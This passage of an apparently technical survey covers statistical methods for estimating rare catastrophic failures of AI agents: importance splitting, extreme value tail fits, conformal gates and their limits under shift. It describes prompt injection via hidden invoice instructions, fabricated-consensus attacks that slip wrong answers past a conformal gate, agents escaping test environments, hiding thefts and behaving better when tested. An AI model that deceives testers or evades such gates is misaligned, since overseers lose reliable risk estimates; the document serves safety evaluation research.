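*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Parulekar and Liu, applied adaptive multilevel splitting to the same task in July 2026. Their method works on the activations just before the model scores the possible next tokens. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs, then draws new activations from that distribution. It keeps those for which the target token comes closest to having the highest score, copies them, and spreads the copies out with small random moves. The process repeats until the target token has the highest score. The estimate is again a product of conditional probabilities.

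The best method depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored the errors. When underestimates and overestimates by the same factor counted about equally, splitting generally beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, though the two were nearly tied on the two-layer model by one measure. Quadratic Logit Decomposition performed best when underestimates counted for more, because it tends to overestimate.

A small example shows how this can happen. One estimator always gives ten times the true rate. Another gives five times the true rate half the time and a fifth of it otherwise. With q the true rate and p̂ the estimate, two common penalties are:

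| Penalty | Always ten times too high | Five times too high or too low |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in orders of magnitude, [log₁₀(p̂/q)]² | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Itakura–Saito loss, q/p̂ − ln(q/p̂) − 1 | 1.40 | 1.60 |

The Itakura–Saito loss is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, so the first estimator scores better even though its errors are larger. Someone deciding whether to release an agent might reasonably prefer it. But its tendency to overestimate may not hold for a different model or event, so its estimates can't be treated as upper confidence bounds.

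Scoring also affected the 2024 ranking. The importance sampling methods often find no input that produces the target, so they return an estimate of zero, for which the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known answers. Parulekar and Liu point out that testers wouldn't have those answers in practice. When they score the raw estimates with a loss that stays finite at zero, importance sampling loses its lead.

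Splitting in activation space varied more in accuracy from token to token than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, and some of its estimates were far too low because the fitted distribution had the wrong tails. The method may also count activations that no real text could produce. Even the "true" rates are uncertain for the rarest targets, since a target with a probability of one in a billion would be expected to appear only about four times in the reference sample. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification.

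### The distance to agents

None of these studies tested an agent. The experiments on activations used models with at most four layers, inputs whose tokens were independent, and events that were each a single token. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a simple filter could block a dangerous token, and that the harms people worry about involve long stretches of text or interaction with the outside world.

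However, a one-token event can represent a property of a longer output. The Center suggests defining "the model writes buggy code" as a second model answering "YES" when asked whether the code has bugs. Together, the two models form one large network with a one-token output. An agent's trajectory is harder to treat this way because it also passes through command lines, databases and websites, which have no activations to read.

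The Center has since turned to simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies untrained networks with random weights. Its method tracks the means, covariances and higher-order statistics of the activations from layer to layer, without running any input through the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat plain sampling across a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as events became rarer.

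Trained networks are much harder, even when they are tiny. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, while the models behind today's agents have billions. For most of the larger AlgZoo models, including one with 432 parameters, the Center would consider it a major breakthrough to match plain sampling with an estimate based on the network's structure.

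## Extrapolating from near misses with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory can estimate a failure rate from near misses alone, unlike importance sampling and splitting. Testers score every episode for how close it came to catastrophe, fit a curve to the highest scores, and extend the curve to the catastrophic level. Engineers estimate the size of a 100-year flood the same way, from a few decades of river records. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prefer extrapolation partly because causing many severe failures on purpose may be dangerous, even in a test.

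Suppose an agent pays invoices and sometimes sends money to the wrong account. Testers define a catastrophe as a misdirected payment of more than $810,000. They have never seen one, but in 1% of episodes the agent misdirects more than $100. They score each mistake by the natural logarithm of the amount, which puts the catastrophe threshold 9 units above the $100 threshold. The catastrophe rate depends on how quickly mistakes become rarer as the score rises over those 9 units.

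### Two ways to fit a tail

The older method uses block maxima. Testers divide the record into blocks, such as 100 blocks of 100 episodes, and keep only the highest score in each. If the maxima of larger and larger blocks settle into a stable pattern after rescaling, that pattern must have the form

P(block maximum ≤ z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)).

Here μ sets the curve's location, σ its spread and ξ its shape. Leonard Tippett, who helped derive this result in the 1920s, was studying cotton thread, which breaks at its weakest fibers.

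The second method, peaks over threshold, keeps every score above a high threshold u. For a wide class of distributions, the amount y by which a score exceeds u approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(score > u + y, given score > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The shape ξ is the same in both formulas, but the scale σ generally differs. Peaks over threshold usually makes better use of the data, because the block maxima method discards the second-highest score in a block even when it is higher than the maximum of another. Block maxima suits records that keep only the worst event of each day.

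If ξ is zero, the second formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and each additional unit of score cuts the frequency by the same factor. If ξ is positive, each additional unit cuts the frequency by a smaller factor than the one before. If ξ is negative, scores more than σ/|ξ| above the threshold are impossible.

For the payment agent, the catastrophe rate is 0.01 times the generalized Pareto probability at y = 9. With σ = 1, it depends on the shape as follows:

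| Shape ξ | Estimated catastrophe rate | Largest possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | No limit |
| 0.1 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | No limit |
| 0 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | No limit |
| −0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | $2.2 million |
| −0.12 | 0 | $416,000 |

Testers usually can't measure ξ precisely enough to choose between these rows. The standard error of the usual estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of scores above the threshold. In 10,000 episodes, 100 scores exceed the threshold, so the standard error is about 0.1. If the estimate is zero, the true ξ could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2. With σ held at 1, that range gives catastrophe rates from zero to 6 in 100,000. With a million episodes, the range of ξ narrows to ±0.02, but the rate still varies by a factor of five.

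### When extreme scores come in clusters

These calculations assume that the scores are independent. If an agent carries a mistaken belief from one episode to the next, its worst scores tend to arrive together. Statisticians measure this with the extremal index θ, a number between 0 and 1. For a sequence whose statistical behavior doesn't change over time, the highest of n scores stays below a high level u with probability of about

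P(score ≤ u)^(nθ).

The maximum therefore behaves as if there were only nθ independent scores. *Some variations on the extremal index* (Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) explains why θ is also one divided by the average size of a cluster of extreme scores. In one example, each value is the largest of three neighboring random numbers. A very large number then appears three times in a row, so θ is 1/3.

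Ordinary correlation is a poor guide to θ. Suppose each score equals 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, θ is 1, and the most extreme scores eventually occur singly despite the strong correlation. If the noise has heavy tails (a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom), Buriticá and colleagues' formula for the size of the scores gives θ = 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27, so extreme scores come in clusters that average almost four.

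Testers can estimate θ by dividing the number of clusters by the number of scores above the threshold. If 100 high scores form 33 clusters, θ is about 1/3. Clustering leaves the average catastrophe rate unchanged but lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe. At a rate of one in a million over a million episodes, that chance is 63% with independent scores and 28% with θ = 1/3, because catastrophes then occur in clusters of about three on average. Clustering also reduces the evidence about the tail. If testers keep only the highest score in each of the 33 clusters, the standard error of ξ rises from 0.1 to about 0.17.

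A value of θ estimated from near misses may not hold at the catastrophic level, since θ can change as the level rises. Defining θ is also hard when conditions change during the test, such as when testers patch the agent or switch to harder tasks halfway through. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) traces this difficulty back to work from the 1980s.

### Forecasting the most dangerous query

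In February 2025, Jones and colleagues applied extreme value theory to language models. Their score is based on the elicitation probability p, which can differ between two queries even if neither has ever drawn a harmful answer. They convert it to

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, one in 100 has −1.5, and one half has 0.4. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that, for high scores, its logarithm follows a straight line:

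ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n should exceed:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after one of the limiting distributions for maxima. It amounts to using the generalized Pareto formula with ξ fixed at zero. An estimate of ξ from ten scores would have a standard error of about 0.3, so fixing it is sensible if the transformed tail is straight. Jones and colleagues support this assumption by comparing the search for the worst query to training, where the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily with the logarithm of computing effort. Searching more queries, on this view, resembles further optimization. They also point out that the maxima of many distributions approach the Gumbel form.

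On this assumption, ln p shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by a quarter at each further step, the forecast is 10^−4.5 (3 in 100,000) for the most dangerous query in 10,000, and 10^−3.4 (4 in 10,000) for the most dangerous in 100,000. If the second measurement had been ten times as high, at 10⁻⁵, the last forecast would have been 26 times as high, at about 1 in 90.

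### How accurate the forecasts were

The first experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each one, a model wrote 100,000 queries designed to elicit instructions for making it. Jones and colleagues then calculated how likely two Claude models and their base versions (before safety training) were to answer each query with one particular harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, which is 10 to 900 times as many.

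A second set of experiments was closer to agent behavior. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions that set its role) and answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned answer.

The next table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The alternative method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

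| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries that make a key word of that sentence likely | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance that at least one answer is the harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that make a misaligned choice more likely than not | 1.05 | 4.1 |

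An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. The errors in the fourth row are very small partly because the probabilities are high, and a forecast can't miss by much when the true probability is between, say, 0.3 and 1. The error was three times as large on questions where no system prompt in the test set made the misaligned answer more likely than not.

When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for harmful information were within one order of magnitude of the true value. The other 14% may have been far off. In a nearly identical setting with 1,000 test queries, the average error was 1.2 orders of magnitude. If 86% of forecasts were also within one order of magnitude there, the rest must have missed by an average of at least about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

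The forecasts can't serve as upper confidence bounds either. They were too low 34% of the time for the harmful sentence and 24% of the time for misaligned choices, whereas a 95% upper bound should be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as a future improvement.

They also tested a more realistic measure, the share of sampled answers that contained the key information. This required sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, but these forecasts extended to only 10,000 queries. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the cases in which the highest probability rose from below 50% in the test set to above 50% in the larger set. Repeated sampling at this scale is infeasible for agents that work for hours on each task, though importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed.

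Red teams can use even imprecise forecasts. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose between buying many attack queries from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the one that won more often. When the options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

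In all these tests, the test queries and the later queries came from the same source. In practice, later queries can differ because attackers adapt to a model's answers and users find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but their longest forecasts spanned three orders of magnitude, and going from a thousand queries to a billion spans six.

### Forecasts for unseen requests

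Jones and colleagues mostly tracked the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can give the same information in many wordings. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, producing 7,725 requests, and used a random 30% to predict the risk in the other 70%.

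If F(τ) is the share of requests whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

The predictions closely matched the results for the remaining requests.

This test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues used. Angell and colleagues cite extreme value theory but take F directly from the measured requests, without fitting a tail, so their formula assigns zero probability to any request more dangerous than the worst one measured. The random split also put rewordings of nearly every request in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but not whether it can predict the effect of new kinds of request. Wording alone can still have a large effect, since one rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

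### Training models so that their tails can be forecast

In May 2026, Schwarzer and Niekum analyzed why Gumbel-tail forecasts fail. They found three main sources of error:

- **Noise in the highest scores.** The ten highest scores vary from one test set to another. With the usual way of plotting them, this makes the forecast too high on average.
- **Curvature.** If the tail bends away from the straight line, the forecast is too high when high scores are rarer than the line implies and too low when they are more common.
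- **A missing kind of input.** If the most dangerous kind of input is too rare to appear in the test set, the line describes only the other kinds, and the forecast can be far too low.

They checked the forecasts on 85,601 real user prompts labeled toxic in a public dataset, measuring the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecasts for each of the eleven models were too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of 246, with no clear trend by model size. With 5,000 test prompts and a broader set of scores, such as reply length and rated toxicity, forecasts were more often too high, perhaps because those scores level off near a ceiling. Testers therefore can't assume that a wrong forecast will overstate the risk.

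To make forecasts more accurate, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. Without safeguards, this can make the model more dangerous, because raising the test scores is one way to correct a forecast that is too low. In one experiment without them, the forecast improved while the highest chance of a leaked password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks any adjustment meant to raise a risk score.

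The first experiment tested forecast training on a small language model instructed never to reveal a password. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that an algorithm had optimized, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none. Forecast training cut the typical forecast error from about 1.8 orders of magnitude to 0.3, a larger reduction than simply training the model to keep the password secret achieved. It also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. The second experiment used an agent that moves around a grid and must avoid traps, which appeared in about one layout in 700. Forecast training reduced the squared error 14-fold, about as much as ordinary training for better performance did.

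On real prompts, the first version of the training improved the forecasts but left the models answering ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version kept the models usable, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

A model could also lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply, because the score covered only the first word. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a larger model. The untrained version leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled replies, 170 of them after the first word, while the trained version never leaked it. Even if the replies were independent, finding no leaks in 8,064 of them would only put the leak rate below about 1 in 2,700. The samples therefore cannot confirm a fall of dozens of orders of magnitude in a calculated score. The largest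 language model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and none of the models carried out long tasks with tools.

### When near misses don't lead to the catastrophe

Every method in this section assumes that catastrophes are more extreme versions of near misses, with the same causes. That is plausible for the payment agent if its errors come from misplaced decimal points, since moving the point one place turns $100 into $1,000 and moving it four places turns it into $1,000,000. Other causes of large losses would not produce small ones, so near misses would give no evidence of them.

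Suppose, for example, that one invoice in 100,000 contains hidden instructions that make the agent transfer the entire account balance. There is a 90% chance that 10,000 test episodes include no such invoice. In that case, extrapolating from the tail of ordinary mistakes, with ξ = 0, gives an estimated rate of 1.2 in a million, but the true rate is about 11 in a million. If such invoices were ten times as common, there would still be a 37% chance that the test episodes included none, and the estimate would then be too low by a factor of more than 80.

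A capability threshold can make the estimate wrong in either direction. If the bank rejects payments above $50,000, the agent can't cause the catastrophe, however its smaller mistakes are distributed, so the extrapolated rate is too high. If a later version of the agent gains access to an account without that limit, data from the old version may be a poor guide to the new one's behavior. An agent may also try many times to escape its test environment and fail because it lacks one skill. A stronger model with that skill could succeed on most attempts, with no gradual rise in the success rate beforehand.

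An agent may also wait to steal money until it is sure of success. Such an agent has a reason to avoid small thefts, so its record could contain fewer near misses than a careless agent's.

Elicitation probabilities measure the chance of the harmful act itself, so nobody has to judge how close a $10,000 mistake is to an $810,000 one. But the forecast still assumes that the most dangerous tasks in deployment continue the pattern of the most dangerous test tasks. This assumption could fail if a deployment task contains a trigger that raises the probability to near 1, when it was near zero on every test task.

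### Checks that can expose a bad fit

Testers can start by refitting the tail at several thresholds. If the generalized Pareto formula holds above one threshold, it also holds above every higher one with the same ξ, and σ changes by ξ for each unit the threshold rises. If the estimates of ξ drift by more than their standard errors, the threshold is too low or the tail doesn't have this form.

The response lengths that Eshra and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show how much the estimate can depend on the choice of score. About 10% of responses exceeded 878 tokens, and about 1% exceeded 1,719. Extrapolating from those two points with ξ = 0 gives a rate of about 2 in 10²⁴ for 20,000-token responses. The same extrapolation with the logarithm of length as the score gives about 2 in a million. The estimate from subset simulation was 3.35 in 10,000.

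About 0.1% of responses exceeded 8,118 tokens, but the first tail predicts a threshold of only 2,560 tokens for that share. A tester who compared the two thresholds would have seen the error before extrapolating further. A generalized Pareto curve through all three points has a shape of about 0.9 and predicts that 3.4 in 10,000 responses exceed 20,000 tokens. The match is this close partly by luck, since each point comes from about 1,000 responses.

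Held-out forecasts are a more direct check. Testers fit the tail to a small part of their data and forecast the highest score in the rest, as Jones and colleagues did. They should repeat this with many random splits, because one forecast can be right by chance. They should also hold out whole kinds of task, such as every invoice in a foreign currency, to test whether the fit carries over to new kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum add that several forecasting methods should agree. In the password game, their trained models passed this check, and forecasts also improved under five methods that weren't used in training, including a generalized Pareto fit.

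Testers can check whether near misses and catastrophes lie on one continuum by splitting the highest-scoring episodes, which means running many copies from just before the near miss. If some copies make larger mistakes and a few of those go on to make even larger ones, the score is probably measuring progress toward the catastrophe. If thousands of copies all stop at the same point, something such as a payment limit may be holding them back, and the fitted tail shouldn't extend past that point. Records of earlier agents that caused serious losses can also help by showing whether near misses became more frequent or more severe beforehand.

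None of these checks can detect a cause that is absent from all the data. With 10,000 episodes, the invoice with hidden instructions would usually be missing from both the fitted part and the held-out part, so the forecast would pass. A low estimate from the fitted tail therefore doesn't justify lowering the upper bound from the rule of three.

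## What conformal methods can and cannot guarantee

Conformal methods need no assumption about the shape of a tail, but they serve a different purpose from extreme value theory. They set the threshold of a gate, which stops an agent or hands its work to a person when a suspicion score is too high. The threshold keeps the rate of harmful episodes that get past the gate below a chosen level, α, but it doesn't show how often the agent would cause harm without the gate.

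### The ranking argument

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, requires data to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one target population are exchangeable. Suppose testers have scores from 19 calibration episodes, which are used to set the threshold, and a new episode is exchangeable with them. If there are no ties, each of the 20 episodes is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new score exceeds the other 19 with probability 1/20, whatever the distribution of scores.

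Split conformal prediction uses this fact to build sets of possible answers. A model fitted on separate data scores each possible answer, giving higher scores to answers that fit worse. Testers score the correct answers to n calibration questions and take the kth smallest score as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For a new question, the set contains every answer that scores no higher than the threshold. The probability that the set includes the correct answer, called coverage, is at least 1 − α.

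Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the argument to other kinds of error. For a gate on an agent, let Lᵢ(λ) be 1 if episode i is harmful and its suspicion score is low enough to pass a gate with threshold λ, and 0 otherwise. Testers choose the loosest threshold for which

(1 + L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration episodes and α = 5%, the gate may accept at most four harmful ones. If ten were harmful and their five lowest scores were 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38 and 0.47, the gate would accept scores up to just below 0.47. The gate accepts a new harmful episode only if it is among the five lowest-scoring harmful episodes of all 100. Since the new episode is equally likely to be any of the 100, the probability that it is both harmful and accepted is at most 5%.

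The 1 in the formula stands for the new episode, which testers must assume is harmful because they haven't seen it. The argument also requires that a stricter threshold never increases the harm in any episode. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the error can exceed α by almost any amount. An agent gate could violate this condition if stopping an agent halfway through a database migration corrupts the data.

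### A limit on the gate, not a rate for the agent

In this example, the testers chose the 5%. They counted harm in about 10% of the ungated agent's episodes. If the agent had done harm in half of them, the same rule would still have kept accepted harm to 5% by stopping more episodes. A gate with random scores would have the same guarantee, and a gate that stops every episode meets any target.

It also matters whether α refers to all episodes or only to accepted ones. If a gate accepts 10% of episodes, and 5% of all episodes are both accepted and harmful, then half of the accepted ones are harmful. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies the stricter target, the rate among accepted outputs. If the ungated rate μ is above α, a gate must stop at least

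(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of all cases to meet it. For μ = 30% and α = 5%, that is 26%, even with a score that ranks every case perfectly.

### The resolution limit

Even when a threshold lets through no harmful calibration episodes, the left side of the rule is still 1/(n + 1). A gate that accepts anything therefore needs

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

The rule needs at least 19 calibration episodes for α = 5%, 9,999 for one in 10,000, and 999,999 for one in a million. With fewer, it has to stop everything. The same limit applies to losses measured in money. If one episode can lose up to $1 million, keeping the average accepted loss below $10 takes at least 99,999 calibration episodes.

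These numbers are about a third of what the rule of three requires, because the conformal guarantee is weaker. Suppose all 9,999 calibration episodes are harmless and α is one in 10,000. The gate then accepts everything, but the 95% upper bound on the agent's rate is still 3 in 10,000. The conformal guarantee holds because it is an average over campaigns, including those in which harmful episodes turn up and the gate becomes stricter.

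### What the average covers

The guarantee averages over random draws of both the calibration episodes and the new episode, so a particular gate can have a rate above α. In the example with 99 episodes, if the agent's ungated rate is 10%, about 44% of calibration sets produce a gated rate above 5%, and about 9% produce one above 8%. At the resolution limit, the chance of exceeding α is about 37% if the ungated rate is above α. Being 95% sure that a particular gate meets a target of one in a million takes about three million calibration episodes, the same number the rule of three requires.

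The guarantee also averages over kinds of task. If payments make up 10% of episodes and the gate lets harm through in half of those episodes but in no others, the overall rate is 5%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the distribution. Testers can calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of task they name in advance, but the resolution limit then applies to each one. To bound the rate at one in 10,000 for each of 20 kinds of task, they would need about 200,000 episodes in total.

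### Why guarantees for steps don't add up

If each of K steps fails with probability at most α, an episode can fail with probability up to Kα. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, limits each step to α/K so that the whole episode fails with probability at most α. With this correction, testers would need about 10 million calibration episodes to hold the failure probability of a 1,000-step episode to one in 10,000, compared with 9,999 if they calibrated whole episodes.

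*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, August 2026) applied this correction to a security agent that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the variant of an attack. Li tested six open models on two datasets, with overall error targets of 5%, 10% and 20%. At the 10% target, both stages' sets contained the correct label 92.7% of the time on average, though one of the 12 combinations of model and dataset fell just short, at 89.4%. All 12 met the other two targets.

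The Bonferroni correction is needlessly conservative when stages tend to fail on the same cases, but measuring correlations between pairs of stages doesn't fully solve this. Li constructs two three-stage systems whose failure rates match for every stage and every pair of stages, yet one system fails on 73% of trajectories and the other on 96%.

A rate per step can also hide harm even when testers count correctly. If every episode has 20 actions and one of them is harmful, the step rate is only 5%, although every episode involves harm. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate mobile apps, targets the share of executed actions that are harmful. In *G-CARB*, Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) tried a gate based on a similar rate per step. At three of the four settings they display, the step rate stayed within its limit, but 13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5% of episodes involved harm, the same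 as with no gate.

### Calibrating whole trajectories

Treating the whole trajectory as the unit solves this problem, because only the trajectories then have to be exchangeable, and the steps within each one may depend on one another in any way. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) combines the risk scores of all steps into one score and calibrates a threshold for accepting the trajectory. Its loss is zero whenever the system intervenes, so it would not count a database that the agent deleted before the system rejected the trajectory.

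Yu and colleagues count any harm the agent does before it is stopped. Their gate checks each proposed action and stops the agent before the first one whose score exceeds a threshold. To calibrate the gate, they replay logged episodes and find where each possible threshold would have stopped the agent. Replay is accurate only if the gate does nothing except stop the agent, because a warning or a retry could change what the agent does next.

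The gate was tested on two 14-billion-parameter models in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool responses may contain hostile instructions. Each of 200 random splits used 492 episodes for calibration and 492 for testing. Average harm stayed below every limit shown, but at strict limits the gate stopped almost every episode, especially with one of the models. With 492 calibration episodes, the gate could not guarantee a limit below about 0.2%. Random splitting ensured that the calibration and test episodes were exchangeable, which deployment does not ensure. The guarantee covers only the harm that the labels recorded, and nobody had independently checked those labels.

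### When the data shift

An agent's actions partly determine which situations it meets, so an update that makes it bolder will lead it into states that were rare or absent in calibration. Si, Jang and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, when training a system that chooses between a cheap and an expensive model. They used importance weights to correct for the change in situations during training, then recalibrated the finished system on held-out data, with error targets of 10% and 20%.

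Several methods relax exchangeability, but each needs something in its place:

| Method | Guarantee | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory calibration | Average accepted harm of at most α | Future episodes exchangeable with calibration episodes |
| Weighted calibration | The same, after a shift | Correct weights, and the same harm from the same action in the same situation |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Long-run average close to α | Correct feedback after every accepted episode |
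| Gates built on e-processes | Error rate among accepted outputs near or below α at every moment, with high probability | Correct feedback, a score that keeps ranking risks correctly, and limited drift |

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) handles changes in the agent itself by reweighting data from a version known to be safe, as in importance sampling. The method limits how large the weights may become, which keeps the new version close enough to the safe one to meet the target. The weights can be calculated exactly by the developer, but they correct only for changes in the agent, since the method assumes that the environment responds as before.

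If tools or users change instead, nobody knows the correct weights. Opoku and Banahene give more weight to calibration trajectories that resemble current ones, assuming that similar trajectories carry similar risk. If only 50 of 10,000 calibration trajectories resemble the current one, the effective sample size is about 50, which is far too small for a strict target.

Without a correction, the guarantee can fail completely. When Li used a traffic classifier calibrated on one dataset with traffic from another, its prediction sets never contained the correct label, even where the model's top answer was right 78% of the time. The failure was visible because 96% to 100% of the sets were empty.

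### Why a long-run average is little comfort

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), adjusts the threshold as results come in. For a gate, the update is

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(α − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if episode t was accepted and harmful and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. The gate becomes much stricter after a harmful episode and slightly looser after any other. With scores between 0 and 1, the number of accepted harmful episodes among the first T can't exceed

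αT + (1 + η)/η.

This holds for any sequence of episodes, even one that an adversary chooses. Kotte points out that this result follows from the algebra of the update and is not a statistical guarantee about the outputs a gate accepts.

For catastrophes, the second term is far too large. With α at one in a million and η = 0.01, the formula permits 102 catastrophes in the first million episodes. Raising η to 1 lowers this to three, but one catastrophe would then nearly close the gate, which would take about a million episodes to reopen fully. In both cases, the gate tightens only after a catastrophe. A hundred million harmless episodes afterward would bring the average down without undoing the damage.

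The update also loosens the gate during a harmless stretch, whether the agent was safe or merely lucky. Even with stable data and a perfectly set threshold, the number of errors varies by chance, by an amount proportional to √T. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that a method can hold the count closer to αT than that only by repeatedly moving away from the correct threshold. Such a method has to permit extra errors after a lucky run, which makes no sense if each error is a catastrophe.

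Kotte's tests on tasks such as question answering and extracting names from text show that the method can also miss its target after an abrupt shift. When he moved thresholds from one dataset to another, 14 of 16 cases violated the target, both with a fixed threshold and with adaptive updates at each of seven step sizes. But under gradual change, adaptive updates cut violations from 60% to 4%.

### Gates that accumulate evidence first

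*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, May 2026) runs a separate e-process for each of 15 thresholds. Each e-process measures the evidence that the error rate among released answers would be below α at that threshold. The gate uses the loosest threshold with enough evidence and releases nothing if none has enough. The evidence stays valid at every moment, so an operator doesn't have to wait for a long-run average.

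The experiments covered targets from 5% to 40% on medical, legal, financial and scientific questions, with automatic checks of each answer. In 480 replayed streams of questions, the new method never violated its target. Ordinary conformal risk control also had no violations, but it released nothing in 26 of 48 settings. In another 160 streams, ordered to make the task harder, adaptive conformal inference violated the target in 135. The new method had no violations in these streams, but it released nothing in 9 of the 16 settings. In 100 replays built from five live runs, with the models updated between rounds, the new method also had no violations.

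The theorem behind the method is weaker than these results because it allows the error rate to exceed α by an amount that shrinks as the gate releases more answers. The method also doesn't reduce the number of outputs needed to certify a very low error rate. A target of one in a million would still take about three million harmless outputs, which the operator would have to collect in a sandbox because the gate stays closed until then.

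### Social pressure among agents

A conformal guarantee can fail when agents read one another's messages, even if their tasks stay the same. In September 2026, Hu and Su, in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open models for 90% coverage on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. When the models then saw the same questions with a fabricated conversation in which every other participant gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell to 74%.

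An attacker can sharply reduce coverage on a small group of questions while only slightly reducing average coverage. Hu and Su combined the four models into one system and attacked only the 10% of questions on which it reported the least confidence. An attacker can identify these questions without knowing the correct answers. Coverage on them fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%. When they attacked every question, coverage on a similar low-confidence group fell from 87% to 47%.

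The pressure also got wrong answers past a gate that acts when only one answer remains in the set and otherwise asks a person. When the pressure changed the combined system's top answer from right to wrong, the gate acted on the wrong answer 12% of the time. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, it did so 71% of the time. Vulnerability varied widely across models. Gemma-9B kept its average coverage at 90%, although it too lost coverage on its low-confidence questions.

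The usual corrections didn't solve the problem. Weighting questions by frequency changes nothing, because the questions haven't changed. With a separate threshold for each model, three of the four models still fell well short of 90% coverage. Calibrating on answers given under pressure restored average coverage, but the gate then acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6%. This fix also requires defenders to know in advance what kind of pressure an attacker will apply, and an attacker who controls the messages can change them after calibration.

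## When the agent may know it is being tested

An attacker can make deployment differ from testing by changing what an agent reads. An agent can also create a difference by recognizing tests and behaving better in them. Running more test episodes doesn't help with this, so testers have to limit how much the agent's observations differ between testing and deployment.

### Two agents with the same test record

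Suppose one agent never deletes a customer's database. A second agent behaves the same way, except that it deletes the database whenever it sees live payment traffic, which the tests never contain. Both agents produce the same distribution of test records, so no statistical method can use those records to tell them apart. The rate of deletions in deployment is therefore non-identifiable from the tests, meaning that different rates would lead to the same test data.

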